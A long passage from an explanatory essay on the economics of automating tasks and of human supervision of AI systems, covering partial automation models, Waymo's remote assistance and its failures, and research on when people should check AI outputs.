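To estimate r, Li and colleagues measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. They use entropy, which for n equally likely answers is the natural logarithm of n. Suppose a zoologist has to identify an animal from 500 equally likely species, and AI narrows the list to five. Entropy falls from 6.2 to 1.6. If the zoologist has to end up certain, the AI has done 74 percent of the work. In practice some error is acceptable, so the full formula is

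r = (entropy at the start − uncertainty left by the AI) ÷ (entropy at the start − uncertainty that the job allows).

The link between entropy and time comes from psychology experiments in which people took longer to respond as their choices became more uncertain. Automation is full when r reaches 1, meaning the AI is as accurate as a typical worker.

The estimate of what accuracy costs is based on experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model, and took 4,000 measurements. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how much error remains for a given amount of data, training and model size. The formula shows steeply diminishing returns, as the table illustrates. The larger system uses four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times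 as big, so training it takes 100 times as much computing.

| Task | Labour saved by the small system | Labour saved by the larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Choosing among 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

Each further reduction in uncertainty saves the same amount of labour but costs more than the last. A firm should keep improving its system until the next improvement would cost as much as it saves. If the system reaches a worker's accuracy before that point, full automation is cheapest. If it doesn't, the firm should automate part of the task and leave the rest to people. If the fixed cost is greater than any possible saving, the firm should leave the whole task to people.

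Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the jobs about how often workers make mistakes, and used GPT-4o to estimate how many decisions and categories each task involved. If every firm has to build its own systems, only 10.8 percent of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay, is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

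If all firms in an industry group can use the same system, the share of visual work worth automating rises to 96.7 percent. If the whole economy can use it, the share rises to 99.6 percent, with 95.8 percent fully automated. Even then, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4 percent of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

How much visual work is worth automating also depends on the number of categories involved. With systems shared across an industry group, airport security screeners, whose visual tasks involve at most 15 categories, could hand over 24 percent of their working time, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend 13 percent of their time on visual tasks with around 250 categories, and the model automates less than half of that, all of it partially.

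Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". Their estimates support this for firms that build their own systems. But when the whole economy shares systems, partial automation covers only 3.8 percent of the pay at stake. They treat that case as an upper limit, and firms differ in ways that make sharing harder. Still, many firms now rent AI models from a few suppliers, so the estimates point towards full automation for common visual tasks.

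### What falling AI prices would change

In the model, the price of processor time falls by a factor of 1.22 each year. At that rate, it would take about 23 years for the same money to buy 100 times as much training, which is the difference between the two systems in the table. If the price halved every year, it would take less than seven. Partial automation can last a long time at the slower rate, but at the faster one it looks more like a stage on the way to full automation. The larger system also needs more labelled data, and cheaper processors don't by themselves make that data cheaper.

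The biggest obstacle for a single firm is the cost of engineers, which is $3.49 million over five years in the model. That figure comes from an IBM forecasting project, adjusted for later wage growth. Even if data and computing were free, a firm would have to save more than $700,000 a year in wages on one task to recover the engineering cost. If coding agents cut that cost by 90 percent, the threshold would fall to about $70,000 a year, which many more firms could meet.

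The scaling experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 88 million parameters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models would fully automate reasonably complex tasks in their setting. A firm that rents a large general model may therefore start with accuracy that they treat as expensive to reach.

Other assumptions make partial automation look too attractive. In the model, a person takes over exactly where the AI stops and loses no time. But a zoologist given a list of five possible species still has to look at the photograph, and may have to check whether the right species is on the list. People also accept wrong suggestions, as the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues showed. If working with AI saves less labour than the formula predicts, some firms would do better with full automation and others with no automation.

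Cheaper AI therefore weakens the case for partial automation most when tasks are common and many firms can share them. The case is stronger for rare tasks and for those with many unusual categories. The model holds wages and the set of tasks constant, so it can't show whether people whose time is saved by automation would find other work.

### What the price leaves out

A cheap human answer is useless if it arrives too late. A letter can wait for a keyer, but a car can't wait for a human answer before braking. Methods that save money often add delay. For example, CrowdSynth needs one vote to determine whether to request another, and each stage of Find-Fix-Verify must finish before the next can start. A buyer in a hurry can ask five people at once, but may pay for some unnecessary answers. Quinn and Bederson describe a similar trade-off in translation, where machines suit jobs that have to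 be fast and cheap, and professionals suit those that need high quality.

Human computation also shows the material to strangers, which is acceptable for a picture of a galaxy but may not be for a medical record. Asking five people instead of one exposes the material to all five. Splitting a document into pieces helps, because someone who sees one word of a letter learns little about its writer. But the missing context can make the word harder to read, so protecting privacy may reduce accuracy as well as cost money.

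An average accuracy of 80 percent may come from one worker who is nearly always right and another who is guessing. Workers also get tired, and those who leave are replaced by beginners. A machine is more consistent, but it can repeat the same mistake on a million items before anyone notices. Different people often make different mistakes, so asking five people may add much more information than asking the same model five times.

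People also adapt more easily when a task changes. VoiceDialer became less accurate as employees left and new ones joined, because nobody regularly updated its information about names. A receptionist could ask a caller to repeat an unfamiliar name. Li and colleagues allow for retraining six times a year, which is sensible but adds to the cost. For a task that may change or disappear within months, a company might reasonably pay people more per item to avoid building something it may soon have to replace.

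Human answers can also make later automation cheaper, because a company can use the answers it keeps as labels. CrowdSynth, for example, used votes that volunteers had already given to learn which votes it could do without. Suppose labelling accounts for $100,000 of the $500,000 in the earlier example. A company that had already paid people to do the task and kept their answers could build the system for $400,000 and break even after about 816,000 further items instead of 1.02 million. It would also know how much work there was and which cases were hard. This favours starting with people when the volume is uncertain, even if automation will eventually be cheaper.

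## Can supervision itself be run as human computation?

The volunteers in Galaxy Zoo and the operators behind VoiceDialer did part of each system's main job. A company could hand out the supervision of a system in the same way. When the system's confidence is low, it sends a person a narrow question and uses the answer to continue, so nobody has to watch it the rest of the time.

Suppose a company's software pays invoices and finds two from one supplier for the same amount. It sends both to a clerk to check whether the second is a duplicate. The clerk compares them, answers yes or no, and moves on to a question from another system.

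One clerk can serve many systems this way and, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, doesn't have to watch displays on which almost nothing happens. But the clerk has to answer each question without having followed what the system was doing beforehand.

### Four conditions

The system has to know when to ask. If the software confidently pays a fraudulent invoice, the clerk never sees it. For the whole arrangement,

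share of bad cases caught = share the system asks about × share of those that people judge correctly.

If the software sends 75 percent of the bad invoices to clerks, and they judge 90 percent of those correctly, the company catches 67.5 percent of the bad invoices. Perfect clerks would raise that only to 75 percent. The software could send more invoices, but reviewing each one takes somebody's time, so the company has to choose a threshold for sending them.

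The person must also be able to answer using only what the system sends. Two invoices are enough to spot a duplicate, but they don't show whether the goods arrived. Sending more material helps, but if a clerk has to read the whole file, the question is no longer narrow.

A human's answer has to come in time, or the system needs something safe to do without it. How long it can wait depends on the task, since a question about an invoice can be left until tomorrow but one from a moving truck can't. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody responds to a request for help, Aurora's driverless trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

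Finally, somebody or something has to be able to catch a bad answer before it does harm. A company can ask a second clerk, or have the software compare the answer with data it already has. With invoices, the company may also have time to recover the money.

Driverless taxis are a good test of all four conditions, because their operators already use remote staff in this way on public roads.

### How a Waymo car asks for help

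Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. Its *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern. The car can't determine which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends that question to a remote assistant.

Software passes the request to a free assistant who has qualified to handle that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video. After answering, they return to a pool to wait for a request from another car. On average, the car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry.

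The car's software continues to control it during those seconds and might work out the answer from a better view of the cones. Waymo says that cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves, before an assistant replies.

In harder cases, an assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it. Waymo shows a car that has to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but an assistant's guidance helps this car make more room. The car can reject any such proposal or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

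Waymo therefore calls this advice. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", even if they don't have full control. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters how often the advice changes what a car does.

### How many cars one person covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives three useful figures for February 2026. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time, the fleet had 3,000 vehicles, and it provided over 400,000 rides a week. The supervision ratio, which is the number of vehicles that one person covers, was therefore

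3,000 ÷ 70 = about 43 vehicles per assistant.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 705,600 staffed minutes a week (70 × 7 × 24 × 60), or about 1.8 minutes per ride across 400,000 rides.

The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant overstates how many moving cars each assistant covered, because it includes cars that are charging or parked. If half the fleet was on the road, each assistant covered about 21 moving cars. The figure is also based on the number of people on duty, not the number employed. Filling 70 seats day and night takes 11,760 hours a week, or 294 full-time jobs of 40 hours, which is about ten vehicles per job.

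Both figures measure staffing, not how much help assistants gave. An assistant who waits an hour for a request adds as many staffed minutes as one who answers questions for the whole hour.

Newer data from California come closer to measuring how often the cars get help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops between July and September 2026 in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The number of requests could be much higher. The state's regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. If these stops follow that definition, they leave out every request answered in a few seconds.

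The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both that quarter and the one before. Waymo told Markey in February that its cars' requests per mile had fallen materially over time. The flat stop rate shows no sign of that decline continuing, but two quarters are too few to refute a longer trend, and stops may not change in line with requests.

The fleet has also grown, to at least 3,800 vehicles by September, according to a Bloomberg breakdown that Herger (2026) cites in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* If 70 assistants were still on duty, the ratio would have risen to about 54 vehicles per assistant, but Waymo may well have hired more.

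### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and asked, among other things, how often their remote staff help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies' figures aren't comparable and could mislead. These are fair objections to publishing a raw count, but Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the car's plan, which would exclude requests the car resolved alone. Outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on their assistants without that figure, though it still wouldn't show how often a car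 failed to request help when it should have.

The companies were more open about delays. The table combines the figures in the Markey report with what the companies wrote about remote driving.

| Company | One-way delay between car and remote staff | Can remote staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Only short moves at 2 mph, never used outside training |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | No |
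| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to the car | No |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

Markey's office treats this variation as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The research is less relevant to remote assistance, where a person might take five seconds to look at a scene and answer. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 220 feet in five seconds and 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. Because the network accounts for little of the wait, the total time to an answer, especially on the worst days, would be a more useful figure.

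### When answers come late

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage, according to Waymo's statement in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

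In a later filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the outage. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of them, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, along with long waits for emergency dispatchers.

One person can cover 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If a power cut raises demand to 200 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than four minutes.

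The blackout also shows a weakness in having a car stop when it gets no answer. Stopping protects the passengers, but the car may then block a fire engine. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative admitted stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

To limit the queue, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more staff or offers fewer taxis. A company could also set its cars to request help less often, but then more of them would drive on when they should have requested it.

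### When the answer is wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

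The car sent a narrow question at the right moment and could wait safely for the answer, but the arrangement failed because nothing caught the mistake.

Markey's office suggests that a slow connection may have contributed, and asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence. It objects to Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total and hold local licences, but the assistant in this case was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

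All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". This is believable when the advice is a proposed path, because the car can check the path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist. It is much less believable when the advice answers a question of fact. The car sends such a question because its sensor data didn't settle the answer, so it may have nothing reliable to check the reply against.

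It could still use its own doubts. Suppose the car is 90 percent sure that the bus is loading, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 9 ÷ 19,

which is a probability of 32 percent. That is far too high to drive on. A second "No" from somebody else would reduce it to about 2 percent if the two people's mistakes were independent, though both would be looking at the same pictures. The NTSB doesn't say how sure the car was. But software that simply replaces its own estimate with the person's answer throws away the best protection it has against a careless reply.

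### Driving a car from a distance

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more than answer questions. They can move a car a short distance, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla told Markey in a letter that they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. This lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

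The low limit makes sense because a remote driver steers by pictures that are already out of date. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car has moved 4.4 feet since the picture was taken if it is going 10 miles an hour, and 26 feet if it is going 60. The car also has less chance to catch a bad instruction when instructions come continuously. Tesla checks the connection before accepting commands and limits the car's acceleration as well as its speed.

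Remote driving also takes more labour than answering questions. If a question takes 20 seconds and a rescue takes five minutes, each rescue uses as much staff time as 15 questions, and the driver can't help another car during it. One person can still cover many vehicles if rescues are rare, but Tesla hasn't disclosed how often they happen.

Motional, another robotaxi company, trains its system on paths that its staff have reviewed, so that its cars will need less help. It told Markey that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent in 2026. That is good evidence that its cars got better at going round these obstacles relative to handling other problems. It doesn't show that requests for help fell overall, because the share would also fall if other kinds of request grew.

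### What nobody can send as a question

People sometimes have to step in without a request from the machine. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. That decision depended on the state of the whole city and on how much disruption the company was willing to cause, and no single car had information about either. People also have to set the cars' aims, such as how long to wait at a dark traffic light before the delay to other traffic matters more than certainty.

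A car can send questions only about problems it detects. Waymo's remote assistants don't watch its cars, so they normally learn of a problem only when a car contacts them. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes this as a limit of remote supervision when cars or the public need urgent help. More monitoring would catch some of these problems, but it would bring back the dull work that answering questions was supposed to replace, and each person could supervise fewer cars.

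Emergencies also need somebody to take charge. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Waymo has a separate US team of its most experienced assistants for such work, who talk to passengers and police, collect information for regulators and arrange towing.

Responsibility is even harder to divide into questions. Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may be sensible quality control, but the assistant sees the scene for only a few seconds, and the company chose the route, the wording of the question and how the car responds to a "No". It therefore makes little sense to hold the assistant responsible for the result.

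### What happens to the driver's job

A taxi driver used to do all of this as well as drive. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 experts to find out who does each part of the job now. The table gives some of their results.

| Task | Traditional taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Taking payment | Driver | App |
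| Answering passengers' questions | Driver | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with accidents and breakdowns | Driver | Field support worker |
| Remote monitoring and help | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

One interviewee had been in a robotaxi when a remote assistant came on to remind a passenger to fasten her seat belt. Another said that very little technology could replace "the people helping people part of it". For example, a remote assistant can't help somebody with a wheelchair the way a driver can.

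Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) argue in a later paper, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, that studies of automation miss much of the change when they look only at driving. When companies automate one task, they regroup the others into different jobs, in three patterns that the paper calls distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. The driver's old job looks like a case of distributing, because its remaining tasks are now split among several people.

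These new jobs don't make up for the old ones. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, used observations, documents and 27 interviews to compare the costs of traditional taxis and robotaxis. They estimate that switching to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. Former drivers wouldn't necessarily get those jobs, and the remote ones could be in another country, as with Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

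Labour remained a significant cost in the model, though robotaxis were still cheaper to operate than traditional taxis. Costs were very sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number was low, but companies soon reached economies of scale. For example, if a remote assistant costs $30 an hour, the hourly cost per vehicle is $30 when the assistant covers one vehicle, $3 for ten, and about 70 cents for 43. Going from 43 to 100 would save only another 40 cents per vehicle-hour, and fewer people would be available to help when the traffic lights go out.

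## Which decisions should a person check?

A robotaxi requests help when its software has difficulty processing a scene, but most AI systems in offices don't send such requests, so somebody has to decide which of their outputs a person should check.

### What a check costs and what it saves

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this as a choice that a worker makes about a task. The worker can do the task by hand, which takes some time and has some chance of success. Or the worker can run the AI, which usually costs very little, and then choose how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort finds a larger share of the AI's errors, but each extra minute of checking finds fewer than the last. A worker who finds an error redoes the task, which takes as long as doing it by hand in the first place. For a task given to the AI,

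average time = time to run the AI + time to check + (chance of an AI error × share of errors found × time to redo the task).

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, the AI gets it right 90 percent of the time, and a 10-minute check finds 80 percent of its errors. In 100 tasks, the AI makes ten errors and the checker finds eight. Checking takes 1,000 minutes and redoing takes 480, so checking adds an average of 14.8 minutes to each task. If the redone work is always right, it also removes 0.08 errors per task. Checking therefore pays only if an undetected error costs more than

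14.8 ÷ 0.08 = 185 minutes.

The formula for time has no term for the harm from an undetected error, so this example adds one, measured in minutes. Huang and colleagues do include a loss from failure elsewhere in their model, in the worker's overall payoff, and their version gives the same 185 minutes.

The table compares the worker's three options by time and harm. It assumes that the AI is free to run and that a person working by hand is always right.

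| Cost of an undetected error | By hand | AI, unchecked | AI, with a 10-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 60 | 10 | 16.8 |
| 600 minutes | 60 | 60 | 26.8 |
| 6,000 minutes | 60 | 600 | 134.8 |

Checking the AI's answer takes the least time overall when an error wastes between 185 and 2,260 minutes (about 38 hours). Below that range the worker should use the answer unchecked, and above it they should do the task themselves.

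The upper limit, and so the case for keeping a very important task away from AI, depends heavily on how reliable the person is. If the person also gets 2 percent of tasks wrong, checking remains the option that takes the least time, including time lost to errors, until an error loses about 470 hours.

### Why two similar workers may behave differently

In this model, each task a worker gives to the AI changes their payoff by the same amount, so the best share to give it is either none or all. A small difference in checking ability can therefore switch a worker from giving the AI no tasks to giving it all of them, or the reverse.

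Suppose an undetected error is as bad for the worker as losing 3,000 minutes, and the rest of the example stays the same. A worker whose 10-minute check finds 84 percent of errors averages 63 minutes a task with the AI, counting the loss from undetected errors, so they work by hand. A colleague who finds 86 percent averages 57 minutes and gives every task to the AI.

Now suppose their employer loses 6,000 minutes to each error. The employer loses 60 minutes per task with the first worker, who makes no errors, and an average of 99 minutes with the second, who lets errors through in 1.4 percent of tasks. If the first worker improved slightly at checking, they would switch to the AI and become less valuable to the employer. Neither worker shows automation bias, because both calculate correctly, but they use their own losses rather than the employer's.

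Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can have the same effect, because it gives poor checkers a reason to stop working by hand before they can check well enough. An employer could give workers a larger stake in the result or, if it can observe their checking, pay them for it. Real workers probably switch less abruptly. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with reliance on the AI, some workers gave it only part of their tasks, though the other patterns remained.

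Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to the records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI, and the AI alone got 14 right. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. In the model's terms, the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. Using the AI seems to have saved time but lowered quality, though the difference in quality is only two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to connect the model to data, not as a test of it.

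### Leaving the confident cases to the machine

The calculation so far treats every AI answer as equally likely to be wrong. But many systems can give a probability with each answer, which makes selective automation possible. The machine decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest, as in mail sorting. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a method for setting the confidence threshold when a decision has two possible answers.

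The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. The method requires x to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 70 percent of the statements given a probability of 70 percent are true. An engineer can calibrate a system by comparing its past probabilities with whether the statements turned out to be true. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly.

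A machine that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so its accuracy is the larger of the two. The company should send a statement to a person when V(x) is higher than the machine's accuracy, and otherwise let the machine decide.

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI alone, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. Selective automation improves accuracy only because real people sometimes see a good answer and choose a worse one.

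Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. They used statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia, 65 percent of them true, and had GPT-4o judge each one without internet access. In July 2024, they had 1,501 Americans recruited online each judge 30 statements with the AI's probability shown. Participants could look things up, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance of winning $20.

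People judged 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, almost the same as the AI would have alone (73.3 percent), but they did well on different statements. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, and so could only guess, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave 24 percent, people were right about 73 percent of the time, but always answering "false" would have been right 76 percent of the time. People were more accurate than the AI when it gave a probability between 33 and 69 percent, and less accurate outside that range.

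In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues compared different arrangements by giving about 2,000 new people 40 statements each. The table shows four of the arrangements and the AI's own score.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's probability? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
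| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes | 74.9% |

When people decided every case, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Once the high-confidence cases were automated, the same advice added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This happened because advice is most useful when it is confident, and selective automation had already removed the cases where the AI was confident. On the remaining statements, the AI gave probabilities between 33 and 69 percent. Learning that the probability is 45 percent rather than 60 tells a person very little, and V(x) was nearly flat over this range. A better way of combining the AI's probability with the person's own estimate wouldn't have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical formula that used both, and it reached only 75.3 percent.

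The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, not on how the software words its advice or why it sent them the case. That assumption let Agarwal and colleagues predict the results of arrangements they had not yet tried. Their predictions from the first round were all within 1.6 points of the second-round results, which is good evidence that the method works for this task. The predictions underestimated how well people did without advice, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

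### What the people were still worth

Whether those people were worth paying depends on how long they worked as well as how much they improved accuracy. In a later calculation on 5,000 of the statements, the best arrangement with GPT-4o sent 45.5 percent of them to people and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. At about 45 seconds a statement, people would work about 15 minutes for each extra correct answer.

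Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web search. Sol alone was right 86.4 percent of the time. The best arrangement sent people 13.9 percent of the statements and raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points, or one extra correct answer for every 26 minutes of work. Having people decide every statement with Sol's advice would have lowered accuracy to 83 percent.

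These are estimates, because nobody reran the experiment, and they assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at 20 of Sol's supposed errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Still, it is clear enough that as the AI improved, fewer cases were worth sending to a person, and sending each one helped less.

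### Why people don't make better use of advice

The fact-checkers went wrong mostly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people judged every statement with the AI's advice, while having them weigh the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1 points.

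An earlier experiment with professionals found the opposite problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions for the cases they were diagnosing. In their summary, the radiologists weighed their own evidence about right but gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve as an independent opinion. Withholding the prediction made the radiologists more accurate on some cases.

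Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the probability of a diagnosis at 50 percent, and the AI puts it at 90 percent. Someone who gave the AI full weight would end up at 90 percent. Someone who gave it the weight that the radiologists did would reach only 64 percent, and someone who gave it the weight that the fact-checkers did would reach 85 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs misjudge their own abilities but trust the advice, though two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this. The experiments do show that a company should find out which of these mistakes its reviewers make before it trains them, because telling the fact-checkers to trust the AI more would have achieved almost nothing.

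### When advice does help

A second opinion should get full weight only if it is independent of the first. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the chance that a patient has the disease to 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient and they relied on different evidence, the chance rises to 83 percent.

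But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, and the true figure is still 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83 percent.

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each hold some of the clues about a case. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person combines the two opinions as if there were no overlap, and so counts the shared clues twice. The model compares the errors of the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI's advice.

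The next table gives the results for a person whose evidence about the case is exactly as informative as their background knowledge. Each figure is the amount of information in the AI's opinion divided by the amount in the person's own evidence.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Below 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
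| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the person already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, they always do better with its advice than alone. When they already have more than half, advice from a weak AI makes them do worse, because counting the shared clues twice does more harm than the few new clues do good. In this illustration, when the overlap is more than 75 percent, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. Whatever the overlap, a strong enough AI does best alone, unless people learn to combine its advice with their own evidence more accurately. A person who allowed for the overlap perfectly would never do worse for seeing the advice.

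The fact-checking results fit the first row fairly well. People's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated, so the overlap was probably low, and advice helped the people who decided every case. The AI alone still did slightly better. The match is loose because the model leaves out overconfidence, which was the fact-checkers' main mistake. Amin and colleagues point out that Agarwal and colleagues' assumption about V(x) usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. A company whose staff and software read the same files should therefore test an arrangement directly before relying on V(x).

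The practical advice is to build AI systems that predict what their users are likely to miss. An AI that reads a patient's ten-year history may help a radiologist more than one that is slightly better at reading the X-ray they both see. There are no published figures yet for the overlap between the person and the AI in a given job, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring it to future work.

### When checking can stop

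If an AI makes few enough errors, checking it isn't worthwhile at all. In the opening example, suppose an undetected error costs 600 minutes. Finding one saves 540 minutes, because redoing the task takes 60. A 10-minute check that finds 80 percent of errors then breaks even at an error rate of

10 ÷ (0.8 × 540) = 2.3 percent.

The company could stop checking if the AI's error rate were lower than this, but it has to find out the rate first. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies a rule that statisticians use in medicine. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below q, the company needs about 3/q audits with no errors.

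The rule works because if the error rate were q, the chance of k clean audits in a row would be (1 − q)^k, which falls to 5 percent when k is about 3/q. For an error rate of 2.3 percent, k is about 130. In Lijo's example, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate falls below 0.85 percent, and it takes 352 clean drafts to show that the AI's error rate is that low.

An audit has to be better than an ordinary check. If the 10-minute check misses one error in five, a run of clean checks partly reflects missed errors, and the company needs about 160 clean checks instead of 130. The rule also assumes that errors are independent. It covers only the kind of task the company audited, so a certificate earned on routine invoices doesn't cover unusual ones. A new version of the AI needs a new set of audits.

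For ordinary office mistakes, this isn't a heavy burden, because a company that already checks every output can count the results. The burden is heavier for rare disasters. If an undetected error causes a loss of 60,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.02 percent, and the company would need more than 14,000 audits that find no errors before it could stop. Where a single mistake could be catastrophic, no realistic number of audits would justify stopping.

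Lijo's model also implies that replacing an AI with a better one may make work faster but no more accurate, because the worker responds by checking less. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if it gets through. A careful worker should then check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and for less than one minute if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. A better AI improves accuracy only once it is so good that the worker stops checking. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each figure to its source, does reduce the number that get through.

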